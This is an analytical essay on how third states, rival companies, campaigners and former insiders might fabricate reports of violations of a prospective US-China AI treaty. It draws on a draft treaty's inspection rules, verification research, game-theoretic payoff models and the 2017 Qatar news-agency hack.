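# Fabricated reports of AI treaty violations by third states, companies, campaigners and former insiders

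## What a violation report does, and who besides the treaty parties could gain from a false one

Governments that agree to limit a weapon or technology usually want a way to catch each other cheating. They rely on satellites, inspectors, and people inside the restricted programmes who tell outsiders what they have seen. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI development would probably need such insiders more than most such agreements do, because a forbidden training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) can look much like a data centre's ordinary work from outside the building.

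A *violation report* is a claim, sent to a treaty body, a government or the press, that a party is breaking an agreement. The *treaty body* is the organisation that receives such claims and carries out inspections. An *insider claim* is a violation report that rests on the word or documents of someone said to work, or to have worked, inside the accused organisation. A report is *fabricated* if its author knows that the central claim or the evidence is false. The two signatories have obvious reasons to fabricate reports about each other, but so do some *third parties*, meaning anyone other than the states bound by the agreement. Some of these are *spoilers*, who gain more without an agreement and try to make it fail. Others don't oppose the treaty but want a competitor searched, or a reward.

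No binding treaty of this kind is in force in early December 2026, so nobody has yet been able to fabricate a report that one was violated. Analysts have to reason by analogy from draft agreements, arms control, business disputes, research on whistleblowers and a few recent AI cases.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reprinted both governments' wording in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The two versions match almost clause for clause, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where China's State Council writes "AI". Neither arrangement sets any limits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before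 the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The alert channel that the United States and China were still developing on 12 November is for accidents. It would carry alerts about serious incidents involving each country's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring large companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The channel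 is no use to an engineer who believes her employer is cheating, because there is not yet a rule for the employer to break.

The leaders came closer to a rule at their November meeting in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech portal Centrum.cz, reported that China's foreign ministry wrote that AI should remain under human control but did not mention limits on military systems. The article also raised the question of whether a commander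 would have to confirm every strike or only the operation as a whole. At the end of the month, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Anyone reporting a real breach would therefore have no text to quote and no office to write to, while a false report would be easier to make because no agreed procedure exists that could clear the accused.

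### The draft treaty's route from a tip to an inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a full draft treaty with commentary, and it includes both rules that a state could break and an office that would receive complaints. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superhuman AI until it can proceed safely. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban keeping a cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility.

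The chip limit does much to prevent large training runs. At the draft's figure for an H100, sixteen of them running at full capacity would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need twelve days. A report of a hidden hall with a thousand chips is therefore a serious accusation, and an inspector who arrives a month later may be unable to confirm or refute it.

Article X of the draft defines "Covered Whistleblowers" as people who "in good faith" give the coalition, or any one party, "credible information" about actual, attempted or planned violations. They can be employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers or "other persons with material information", a phrase that could cover someone who never worked at the accused site or who comes from a country outside the treaty. Family members and close associates who help, or who are in danger because of the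 disclosure, get the same protection.

The inducements to report are mostly protections. Parties must prevent retaliation, including dismissal and imprisonment, and non-disclosure agreements cannot block a report. Informants can report through confidential channels, anonymously if they wish. Parties also offer them and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, with travel documents and secure transit. Only the commentary discusses payment. There, Scher and colleagues note that states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but that this may look like paying citizens to defect.

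The draft's list of twenty defined terms includes neither "good faith" nor "credible information." Good faith bears on who deserves protection, while credible information is the condition, in a later paragraph, for inspecting a suspected site. An informant who lies about how he got a document could therefore forfeit his claim to asylum and still set off an inspection because the document looks genuine.

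A violation report can lead to a *challenge inspection*, a visit to a suspected site at short notice because of a specific allegation. A division of the treaty body collects and analyses tips and the parties' own intelligence. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, then decides whether to ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. An inspection needs consensus. Once the council has called for one, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and during that time officials from a party may search people and vehicles that leave. The accused party and the requesting party must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

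Another version of the text, *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It website, requires a majority of the council instead of consensus. On a council of two, a majority is both members, so the rules are equivalent. On a larger council, a majority could send inspectors into a member's territory over its objection, and a skilful false report would have to convince only the other members.

### Whistleblowers among six layers of verification

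Informants would be only one source of evidence about compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, network taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and analog sensors that record things such as power draw. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work.

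The human layers of verification would be ready before the technical ones. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have precedents. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on testimony in the years when it had the least hardware to check it against. Baker and colleagues stress that a violation might go unreported because the violator might involve only a few loyal and closely watched people. In a footnote, they warn of the opposite danger, that financial rewards "could incentivize employees to make fake allegations", and suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. Outsiders who pose as employees, or who use them, are a separate problem that the footnote does not address.

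### One report, step by step

Suppose a treaty like the draft is in force, and someone reports that a thousand undeclared chips are training a model in a warehouse outside a Chinese city. The warehouse could equally be in the United States.

The person who signs a false report may not be the person who made it up. A third party can invent an insider, pay a real one to lie, or give forged papers to a real employee who believes them. That employee is then an *intermediary*, a person or outlet that passes on a report and hides who made it. A cover story is easy to choose because many kinds of people might know about a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues list AI researchers, senior officials, construction crews, security guards, chip and energy suppliers and finance staff, among others. A fabricator has to imitate only one of them, and imitating a procurement clerk takes far less technical knowledge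 than imitating a researcher. Most third parties gain nothing at this point, except an informant who mainly wants to leave the country, since nothing in Article X requires an inspection before asylum.

Under the draft, only parties can request an inspection or raise a formal concern, so a state outside the agreement has to go through an individual, a friendly party or a newspaper. The treaty body's own reporting line is attractive to such a state because it accepts anonymous messages, and the treaty body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. One forged letter therefore reaches both governments, one of which is the accused. The treaty protects the informant's name, but the letter's contents may seem to point to a particular office as the source, and a security service may start questioning engineers who wrote nothing. This helps anyone trying to undermine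 the treaty, even if the treaty body dismisses the letter, because frightened engineers are less likely to send true reports.

Then staff make a first assessment. They look at *provenance*, the record of where a document, image or statement came from and who has handled it, and try to judge how much the message should change their estimate that a violation occurred. The useful measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one suspicious warehouse in a hundred hides a training run, and that real violations produce a message like this 40% of the time while innocent warehouses attract one 2% of the time. The ratio is 20, and the message raises the probability of a violation from 1% to about 17%. Now suppose spoilers send enough fakes that innocent warehouses attract such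 messages 10% of the time. Even if staff refute those fakes, the ratio drops to 4, and the same message from an honest engineer raises the probability only to about 4%.

If the claim survives assessment, the council can act on it or someone can take it to the press. China, in this example, has a veto on the council, so an inspection would need its consent. Consent means foreign inspectors in the building and searches at the gate, and a rival company may value that disruption whatever the inspectors find. The inspection also uses up one of the year's twenty. Refusing could hurt China too, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a verification regime can presume that an uncooperative state is hiding a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. A fabricator can therefore gain from either answer. A public accusation bypasses the council, which suits anyone who wants attention, because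 the story runs before any inspector has seen the warehouse and the correction may draw fewer readers.

The last step is the other party's reaction. When one party raises a formal concern under the draft, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification. Scher and colleagues made these deadlines short in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting alone, but the draft does not require them to wait. A party with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project may take Protective Actions, which include cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The council reviews these actions but does not have to approve them beforehand. A government could also leave the agreement with twelve months' notice. For a state that wants to end the agreement, provoking one of these reactions is the main benefit of a false report, and a refutation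 that comes after the other power has acted may not restore the agreement. A fabricator who can choose when to make the accusation will consider how long it would take to refute.

### Four reports that could read the same

Four different people could send the warehouse message in identical words. The first knows that there are no chips, so the report is fabricated. The second is a clerk who forwarded delivery records without knowing that a foreign intelligence service had forged them. That report is *planted*, meaning that someone fabricated it and passed it through another person to hide its origin. The third is an electrician who saw racks and heavy cooling and took a lawful, declared facility for a secret one. His report is *mistaken*, meaning false but sincere. The fourth is a dismissed manager who wants the company to suffer, but the chips are there, so her report is self-interested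 and true.

The good-faith condition gives poor results in these four cases, since it protects the clerk and the electrician, who are both wrong, and casts doubt on the manager, who is right. Motive is still of some use as evidence because an investigator can use it to work out which forgeries to look for, but it cannot settle whether there are chips in the warehouse.

Six kinds of outsider have a reason to send a false report. The aims in the table are inferred from their interests, and real actors will often have several at once.

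| Actor | What it mainly wants | Where a false report can pay, even if refuted later |
|---|---|---|
| State outside the agreement | Collapse, or delay while it catches up | The other power's reaction |
| Exile or opposition group | Collapse of a deal that helps the government it opposes | Public accusation |
| Rival AI company | Inspection or delay of a competitor | The disruption of an inspection |
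| Campaign group | Publicity and stricter limits | Public accusation |
| Former employee with a grievance | Revenge on the employer | Suspicion that lasts until the inspectors report |
| Paid informant | Money, sometimes asylum | First assessment, if payment comes before confirmation |

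## How the fabricator's aim sets the form, timing and risk of a false report

A government and a dismissed engineer could both forge a letter about a hidden data centre, but they would face very different odds. A simple payoff model can compare those odds and give some idea of when each would send the letter and how much detail they would risk including.

### The payoff model

Let G be the fabricator's gain if someone acts on the report before anyone refutes it. C is the cost of making the report, for instance forging papers or coaching a witness. L is the author's loss if investigators expose the fake and trace it back, which could mean a prison sentence, a lawsuit or a diplomatic embarrassment. S is the probability that the report is still unrefuted when the decision comes, and k is the probability that investigators eventually trace it. The fabricator's expected result is:

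G × S − C − k × L

The loss does not depend on S because investigators can catch an author after the decision as well as before it.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose investigators have a 25% chance of refuting a false report in any given week. The report then survives a two-week wait for a decision with probability 0.75², or 0.56, and a twelve-week wait with probability 0.75¹², or 0.03. Suppose also that a hostile state gains 100 if the report survives until the decision, has a cost of 5 either way, and loses 10 when investigators trace the fake, which they always do in the end. The state can expect about 56 − 5 − 10 = +41 if the decision comes after two weeks, and about 3 − 5 − 10 = −12 if it comes after twelve. It breaks even at about six and a half weeks.

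A named individual who forged the letter would stand to gain only 20 and lose 50, because a court can jail a person but not a foreign ministry. The result after two weeks is −44. Even if the treaty body acted on the letter the same day, the result would be −35, so no timing makes the lie worthwhile.

If anonymity cuts the chance of being traced from certainty to one in eight, the individual breaks even on a two-week decision, and below one in eight they gain by lying. The draft treaty's anonymous channels would therefore lower k for liars as well as for honest informants.

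| Illustrative author (cost 5 in each case) | Gain | Loss if traced | Chance of tracing | Weekly chance of refutation | Result, decision after 2 weeks | Result, decision after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | 100 | 10 | 100% | 25% | +41 | −12 |
| Named individual | 20 | 50 | 100% | 25% | −44 | −54 |
| Same individual, anonymous | 20 | 50 | 10% | 25% | +1 | −9 |
| Exile group accusing a closed country | 100 | 40 | 100% | 5% | +45 | +9 |

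The exile group in the last row loses four times as much as the state if investigators trace the fake, but it still benefits from its report after twelve weeks because outsiders can't get into the country to check.

### Why an early accusation is more believable

The model so far leaves out the audience's reaction to the timing. If fabricators do best by accusing someone just before a decision, people will learn to distrust last-minute accusations. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2018) models the effects of that distrust, using political scandals as its main example.

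In one game-theoretic model, a politician's opponent receives a scandal at a random date and knows whether it is real or fake. She can release it at any time before the election, or never, and wants voters to believe it on election day. Once it is out, voters gradually learn whether it is true, so an early release exposes it to more scrutiny. Scrutiny helps her if the scandal is real and hurts her if it is fake, so releasing it early signals that she isn't afraid of what voters will find.

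Real scandals come out as soon as someone finds them, while fakes come out later on average and sometimes not at all. This pattern lies between two extremes. If fakes copied the timing of real scandals exactly, voters would learn nothing from the date. Releasing a fake early would then expose it to more scrutiny without making it more credible, so its owner would do better to hold it back. If all fakes came out on the last day, voters would heavily discount last-day scandals. As it is, late scandals keep some credibility because a few real ones surface late.

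In one version of the game, as in the payoff model, voters have a constant chance of conclusively debunking a fake. The early part of the campaign can then be free of fakes. In one example, voters start 50% sure that the politician is unfit, and a fake released on the first day has an 86% chance of being debunked before the vote. The formulas then imply no fakes in the first 46% of the campaign. About 28% of opponents with nothing real release a fake before the election, while 63% of opponents with a real scandal release theirs. Faster debunking leads to fewer fakes, released later.

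Limited evidence from US presidential scandals also suggests that false scandals tend to come shortly before elections. In the October 2017 working version of their paper, Gratton and colleagues studied 15 scandals from the first terms of five presidents between 1977 and 2008, dating each by its first mention in the Washington Post. They counted a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed damaging conduct, and as fake if a libel suit succeeded or the politicians involved were cleared. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were scattered over the whole term. The tendency for fakes to come later fell just short of statistical significance over the whole term (p = 0.114). It was clearly significant over the last 60 weeks (p = 0.003), but that test covered only ten scandals. The "fake" category would also include false stories that the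 accuser sincerely believed, not only fabricated ones.

The second test had far more data, covering 403 US flotations. A company going public decides how long investors have to study its prospectus before trading starts, so a firm with something to hide should leave them less time. Companies whose shares later lagged the market over five years had left investors less time, but the data departed from the predicted order when returns were measured over three years. Gratton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether weaker firms shortened the time on purpose.

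### Where a treaty calendar resembles an election

An accusation made shortly before a leaders' summit, a ratification vote or a decision on renewal could do damage that a correction might not undo. The exact date doesn't have to be known, because Gratton and colleagues show that their results still hold when the deadline is random. A burst of accusations in the month before a renewal vote would therefore deserve some suspicion, though some honest insiders will get their information in that month.

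The comparison fails when the report itself sets the deadline. Accusing a candidate cannot bring an election forward, but a spoiler with help from a friendly treaty party can start the draft treaty's five-day clarification period at any time. At a refutation rate of 25% a week, a fake has an 81% chance of surviving five days, but only about one chance in three million of surviving the twelve months' notice that the draft requires for withdrawal. A state that wants to wreck the agreement should therefore aim its fake at provoking a reaction that takes days, such as a cyberattack on the accused site, rather than a formal withdrawal.

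Inspectors can also prove an accusation true by finding the chips, which voters in the debunking version of the game can't do. This gives an honest insider another reason to report early. But a treaty council, unlike voters in an election, can put off its decision until the evidence is in. An accuser who knows that the council will wait loses most of the benefit of a late release.

A very early report can also be suspect. *Make it 'til you fake it* (Boleslavsky and Taylor, 2024) models a game in which real work takes an uncertain amount of time and a fake takes none. The approver benefits only from submissions that arrive after an initial "phase of doubt". The treaty equivalent would be detailed evidence of a large secret cluster that arrives a week after the agreement takes effect, when a real violator would hardly have had time to build it, or a week after someone offers a reward, when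 a real witness would hardly have had time to collect the documents. Investigators would need to consider both how soon the report came after the rules took effect and how close it is to a decision.

The date of the evidence matters as well as the date of the report. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) analyses a game in which a sender holds one piece of genuine evidence about a situation that changes over time. If the evidence carries a verifiable date, the sender releases good news at once, because waiting can't make it look fresh. Without a date, she may hold it back and later pass it off as new. A treaty would make this trick easy. An authentic photograph of a thousand chips in a warehouse may show something legal if someone took it before the limit came into force or before the owner declared the site. A forger would only have to remove the date to present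 it as evidence of a violation.

### Detail persuades, but investigators can check it

The accuser must also decide how much detail to give. One letter might claim that the company is "running undeclared chips at several sites". Another might name the warehouse, the delivery date, the haulage firm and the shift manager. The second letter is much more likely to prompt an inspection, but investigators can check all four details by telephone.

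In the payoff model, detail raises both the chance that someone acts and the weekly chance of refutation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a decision-maker would act on an unrefuted vague letter 20% of the time and on an unrefuted detailed one 90% of the time. Investigators have a 5% chance of refuting the vague letter each week and a 40% chance of refuting the detailed one. For the hostile state in the table, the detailed letter is worth +17 and the vague one +3 if the decision comes after two weeks. If it comes after four weeks, the figures are −3 and +1. The two letters are worth the same at a little over three weeks, so the fabricator would choose the detailed one only when expecting a faster decision.

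A skilled liar would offer plenty of detail that nobody can check. Psychologists who study interviews have a method based on this idea, the *verifiability approach*. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of research on spoken and written lies, describes checkable details as things a person did with or in front of named people, or that left traces such as camera footage, phone records or receipts. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* gives the example of a burglary suspect whose claim to have been alone in her kitchen is harder to check than a claim to have ridden the number 25 bus.

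Liars give moderately fewer checkable details than truth-tellers. *Verbal Lie Detection* cites a meta-analysis of 14 studies with an effect size of 0.42, where 0 would mean no difference between the groups. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found an effect size of 0.49 across a larger set of 28 comparisons. If both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth-teller would give more checkable detail than a randomly chosen liar only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The larger meta-analysis found no evidence that liars compensate with extra uncheckable detail. It also found a smaller effect when participants had an incentive to appear credible, which is a problem for a treaty body because people who fabricate reports to it would have strong incentives. According to *Verbal Lie Detection*, the difference grows when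 interviewers explicitly ask for checkable details.

Game theorists have found strategic reasons for the same behaviour. *Lie Detection* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2022) gives the verifiability approach a game-theoretic foundation in which liars sometimes stay vague to avoid exposure. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) models a listener who must use resources to check a claim. In the arrangement that serves her best, she checks precise claims at random and never checks vague ones. A treaty body limited to twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country might end up with a similar policy, and a fabricator who only wanted to spread suspicion could then avoid inspection by keeping the report vague.

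Vagueness isn't proof of lying, though, because real insiders and impostors both have strong reasons to be vague. An honest engineer may leave out the name of the haulage firm because only three people knew it, and her employer would quickly work out which of them wrote the letter.

### When better checking leads to more lies

More effective checking need not reduce the number of fakes if the fabricator doesn't mind being caught. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a speaker whose lies the listener detects with a known probability. If the listener catches some lies, the claims that pass become more believable, and the speaker can lie more often until the listener is as doubtful as before.

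Suppose the real chance of a violation is 20% and a government will act once it is 50% sure. If nobody checks reports, a state that reports every real violation can also file false reports in 25% of the cases where no violation occurred and still get the government to act. If investigators catch half of the fakes, the state can file false reports in 50% of those cases, and the share that fools the government is still 25%. The state fools the government less often only when investigators catch more than 75% of the fakes. On this account, forensic work that catches only half of the fakes would lead to more forged reports without making anyone safer.

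This result depends on strong assumptions. In the basic version, the speaker commits in advance to a rate of lying that the listener knows, which is hard to imagine in a covert operation, and doesn't care about exposure as such. Subjects in an experiment by Zeeshan Samad of Utah State University did not behave this way. They lied no more often when a fact-checker flagged some of their false messages, which Samad attributes to an aversion to lying. But his subjects were individuals in a laboratory, and an intelligence service hires people to overcome that aversion.

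People also seem to overestimate how persuasive the truth is. *Truth Is (Wrongly) Believed To Be More Persuasive* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) reports experiments in which participants recorded true and false video messages about news events. Most senders whose task was to persuade chose the truth even when they had an incentive to lie, because they mistakenly expected it to be more believable. When persuasion wasn't the task, most followed the incentive and lied. The payoff model may therefore overstate how often private individuals fabricate. Someone who wants to be believed may look for a true complaint first, even if it is less serious.

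### What each actor should be expected to do

These predictions follow from the model and from the interests set out earlier, and any of them could turn out to be wrong.

A *state outside the agreement* stands to gain the most from a false report, can afford good forgeries and has little to fear from a court. It is likely to prefer specific documents, because it wants a reaction within days and can tolerate exposure a month later. It is also likely to pass them through a real employee or a newspaper, which makes the forgery harder to trace and gives it a human source. It will probably act just before a summit or a renewal vote, or during a crisis when the two powers are already close to acting alone. Cases in which a hostile state abandoned forgery after investigators got better at exposing it would be evidence against this account.

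An *exile or opposition group* wants the same collapse but must protect its reputation, because its host government may stop listening after one bad report. It has contacts inside the country, and outsiders can hardly check its accusation, so its reports are likely to rest more on witnesses than on documents and to mix true information with false. Because a refutation may take months, the group can publish earlier than a state would and repeat its claims.

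A *rival company* gains as soon as inspectors enter its competitor's facilities, so its report only has to be believed until then. But a company has assets that a court can seize, so it will probably avoid flat statements that someone could prove false. Similarly, Drugov and Troya-Martinez (2019), in *Vague lies and lax standards of proof*, found that sellers who risk a fine for misleading customers make their advice vaguer the more they bias it. A company's report is therefore likely to give an exact address, because an inspection can't start without one, but be vague about what is happening there. It would probably arrive through a law firm or a former employee of the competitor, shortly before the competitor releases a product or raises money. This prediction would be wrong if companies turned out to accuse rivals openly and in plain terms.

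A *campaign group* signs its own work and depends on donors who trust it, so k is close to 1, L is large, and deliberate fabrication should be rare. The greater danger is that a group publishes someone else's planted report, or exaggerates a true one, in the week of a vote, when it has the public's attention and little time to check.

A *former employee with a grievance* is the named individual in the table and will probably be deterred in most cases. One who does fabricate a report will probably surround the lie with a lot of accurate detail about the building, the managers and the software, which takes no effort to supply and passes any check. Old documents with the dates removed are a likely form, since a former employee's access ended on the last day of work. The timing should follow the dismissal or the court case and have little to do with the treaty's calendar.

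The *paid informant* is harder to classify because the gain depends on when the buyer pays. If the buyer pays before anyone checks the story, S is close to 1 however weak the story is, and the informant mainly needs to supply what the buyer asked about. Such reports should become more frequent soon after someone advertises a reward, and more dramatic as earlier ones earn payment. If the buyer pays only after independent confirmation, most of the gain from a fake disappears, though an informant may still think asylum alone is worth the risk.

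## Third states that want a two-power agreement to fail

A limit on AI development that bound only the United States and China would still affect every other country. Many would welcome it, because they share the risks of an uncontrolled race and have little say in it. A state that wanted the agreement to fail would probably have one of two reasons. It might benefit from the rivalry, since two competing powers each have reason to offer a third country chips, investment or military protection to keep it out of the other's camp. Or it might expect the limits to reach it next. The draft treaty's ban on large training runs would achieve little if a company could move the run to a neighbouring country, so the signatories would soon press others to accept similar rules.

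If the treaty did not restrict a government's own AI programme, that government would gain on the leaders while they paused, and should want the agreement to last. It would want the agreement to collapse only if its own data centres seemed likely to be restricted next. It might also want inspectors to search a foreign competitor, which requires a working treaty. A state with that aim would therefore have reason to send its false reports to the treaty body rather than to a government that might abandon the agreement.

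All of this is inferred from states' interests. Nobody has shown that any particular government plans to sabotage a US-China agreement, and a motive is not evidence of a plan. The closest evidence comes from research on civil wars, a quarrel in the Gulf and Russian influence operations.

### Spoilers in civil wars

The best-known work on spoilers is about armed factions. Stedman (2000), in *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes*, a later version of his 1997 article, defines them as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, world view and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. On his definition, spoilers exist only once at least two warring parties have publicly committed to a pact or signed an agreement. A public commitment is enough, so an AI agreement could have spoilers before anyone signed it.

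Stedman distinguishes inside spoilers, who sign and then fail to carry out their obligations, from outside spoilers, who are not part of the peace process. Insiders tend to work by stealth because they want the process to continue for as long as it strengthens them. Outsiders tend to use open violence, such as assassinating moderates or carrying out massacres when the talks make progress. A state that forges a violation report is an outsider that has to work by stealth, because the accusation is much less persuasive once people know who wrote it.

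The classification of goals carries over better. A *limited* spoiler has a specific demand, such as security or a share of power. A *total* spoiler wants everything and will not change its mind. Between them is the *greedy* spoiler, whose demands grow when it expects few losses and little risk, and shrink when it expects more. A state that forged reports because it feared losing access to advanced AI models might stop if the two powers guaranteed that access. If it were greedy, the same guarantee could encourage it to forge more reports.

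Stedman found that the outcome depended mainly on the custodians, the international actors that oversee an agreement. In Mozambique, the rebel movement RENAMO stalled and threatened to return to war, but eventually disarmed and joined parliamentary politics. In Angola, Jonas Savimbi rejected the 1992 election result, and about 300,000 people died in the renewed war. The custodian was usually the United Nations, which was separate from the warring parties. A US-China treaty would have no comparable custodian, because the accused country would sit on the council that handles the complaint.

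His findings are provisional, as he says, and concern violence within single countries, so we can't use them to estimate how often a false report would succeed. But one of his warnings seems relevant. Custodians sometimes threaten to withdraw to punish a spoiler, which hurts the parties that have complied and rewards anyone who wanted the custodians gone. A treaty body that suspended inspections until forged reports stopped would make the same mistake.

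### Making one side doubt the other's good faith

*Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), by Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter, uses a game-theoretic model to explain how extremists can break an agreement that moderates on both sides want. Each side fears that the other will sign and later take advantage. After an attack, the targeted side has to judge whether the other side's leaders were unable or unwilling to stop it. The attack is much stronger evidence that they were unwilling if they look strong than if they look weak. Extremists are therefore most likely to succeed when the targeted side believes that the moderates on the other side are strong.

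A hidden data centre could work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington is 80% sure that Beijing intends to keep the agreement, and then comes to believe that a Chinese company is running a secret cluster. Such a cluster would be discovered 60% of the time if Beijing were cheating, but only 10% of the time if Beijing were sincere and had firm control over its companies. Washington's confidence then falls to 40%. If a sincere Beijing had weak control, and clusters were discovered 50% of the time, confidence would fall only to 77%.

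A third state that wants the agreement to fail would therefore do best to accuse the party that seems to have more control over its companies, and to claim that that party's officials knew of the violation. Each time the accused government shows it can police its companies, it makes the next accusation more damaging.

*The Strategies of Terrorism*, a later article by Kydd and Walter, describes when such attacks happen. Hamas's violence coincided with the ratification and implementation of accords in the Oslo peace process, and it increased before the Israeli elections of 1996 and 2001. Iranian radicals seized American hostages in 1979, three days after Iran's relatively moderate prime minister met the US national security adviser and shook his hand for the cameras. These examples show that sabotage can follow the diplomatic calendar, but not how often it does, because they are not a count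 of all attacks.

The argument fails if the moderates look weak, or if the two sides already trust each other enough to carry on despite attacks. It also needs adjusting for false reports. After a bombing, people know that an attack happened and doubt only what it means, whereas a forger must first persuade them that something happened. Kydd and Walter recommend monitoring and verification by third parties to reduce each side's uncertainty about the other. Verification should protect a treaty better against forgers than against bombers, because inspectors can visit the building named in a false report and find no chips there.

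### How an outsider's message can trigger conflict

In the game that Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, analyse, an outsider makes conflict more likely without attacking anyone or producing any evidence. Two leaders, A and B, decide at the same time whether to be hawkish or dovish. Under an AI treaty, the hawkish choice might be to resume forbidden training and the dovish choice to respect the limits. Two dovish leaders get 0 each. A hawkish leader facing a dovish one gains μ, and the dovish one loses d. Being hawkish also has a cost, c, which differs between leaders and which each keeps private. If a leader thinks that the other will be hawkish with probability p, the hawkish choice is better by:

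μ − c + (d − μ) × p

If d is larger than μ, so that being caught out hurts more than a head start helps, each side becomes tougher the more it expects the other to be tough. Economists call such choices *strategic complements*.

This example uses the published equations with μ set to 20, d set to 60, and costs spread evenly between 0 and 100. With no outsider, leaders are hawkish if their cost is below about 33. Both are dovish 44% of the time and both are hawkish 11% of the time.

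The example now adds an outsider who knows A's cost exactly and can make one public statement. The outsider wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish. If A is firmly hawkish or firmly dovish, a statement would only alarm B, so the outsider stays silent. The outsider speaks only when A is wavering, which in this example means a cost between about 34 and 44. B knows this, so when it hears a statement it infers that A is about to turn hawkish, and becomes hawkish itself 60% of the time. A expects that reaction and turns hawkish, even though a leader with a cost of 40 would have kept the peace without the statement.

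The outsider speaks only about 10% of the time, but the chance that both leaders remain dovish falls to 36%, and the chance that both are hawkish rises to 18%. Some of the harm comes from the outsider's silence, because B infers from it that A is not a waverer. All the waverers would have kept the peace without the outsider, so B becomes slightly more hawkish too.

Both leaders would be better off if they could ignore the outsider, but Baliga and Sjöström explain why this is hard. Each leader wants the other to stand down whatever their own plans are, so a leader's appeal for calm isn't evidence that they plan to stand down themselves. A leader who doesn't respond to a provocation may also look weak at home. If the political reward for toughness is large enough, and some further conditions hold, provocation works in the only equilibrium.

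The result has several limits that matter for a treaty:

- If μ is larger than d, toughness makes the other side back down, and a hawkish outsider has no influence. In a later bargaining model, Baliga and Sjöström (2016), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found that this happens when conflict is very costly or moving first brings little advantage. Two powers that expected a broken treaty to be ruinous for both might be in that position.
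- An outsider who doesn't know how committed leader A is can make matters worse for itself. When tension is low, the statement may make B hawkish while A remains dovish.
- The outsider in the model wants only one side to be hawkish. A state that wanted both powers to abandon the treaty would make the statement whatever it knew about A, so B would learn nothing from it.

The last point applies to a typical third-state spoiler, whose open accusations should have little effect if everyone knows its aims. The model doesn't include forged evidence or hidden authors, but it suggests why such a state would need them. An accusation that seems to come from a frightened engineer isn't associated with the state's known bias.

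### False quotations on Qatar's news agency, 2017

In May 2017, hackers put false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of the state news agency, and less than two weeks later four countries broke off relations with Qatar. The Independent's *UAE hacked Qatari government sites, sparking regional upheaval*, a reprint of the Washington Post's story of 16 July, gives the fullest account. The hack came just after Donald Trump had met the Gulf leaders in Saudi Arabia and declared them unified. According to US intelligence officials, senior members of the UAE government discussed the plan on 23 May. Early the next morning, the false quotations appeared on the agency's site, with the emir praising Hamas and calling Iran an "Islamic power".

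Qatar says it sent alerts within 45 minutes that the information was false. Later that morning the same false quotations appeared on the agency's YouTube channel, and similar material appeared on government Twitter accounts. Saudi government outlets kept broadcasting the reports after the alerts. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt banned Qatari media, and The Daily Star's *UAE behind Qatar media hacking* (2017) reports that they cut diplomatic and transport ties on 5 June. The Saudi-led countries ordered Qatari nationals to leave.

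The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the country had "no role whatsoever" in the alleged hacking, and the UAE minister Anwar Gargash told the think tank Chatham House that the story was untrue, according to DW's *UAE denies Qatar media hack* (2017). The attribution to the UAE rests on officials who spoke anonymously and said it was unclear whether the UAE had carried out the hack or paid someone else to do it. The CIA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment.

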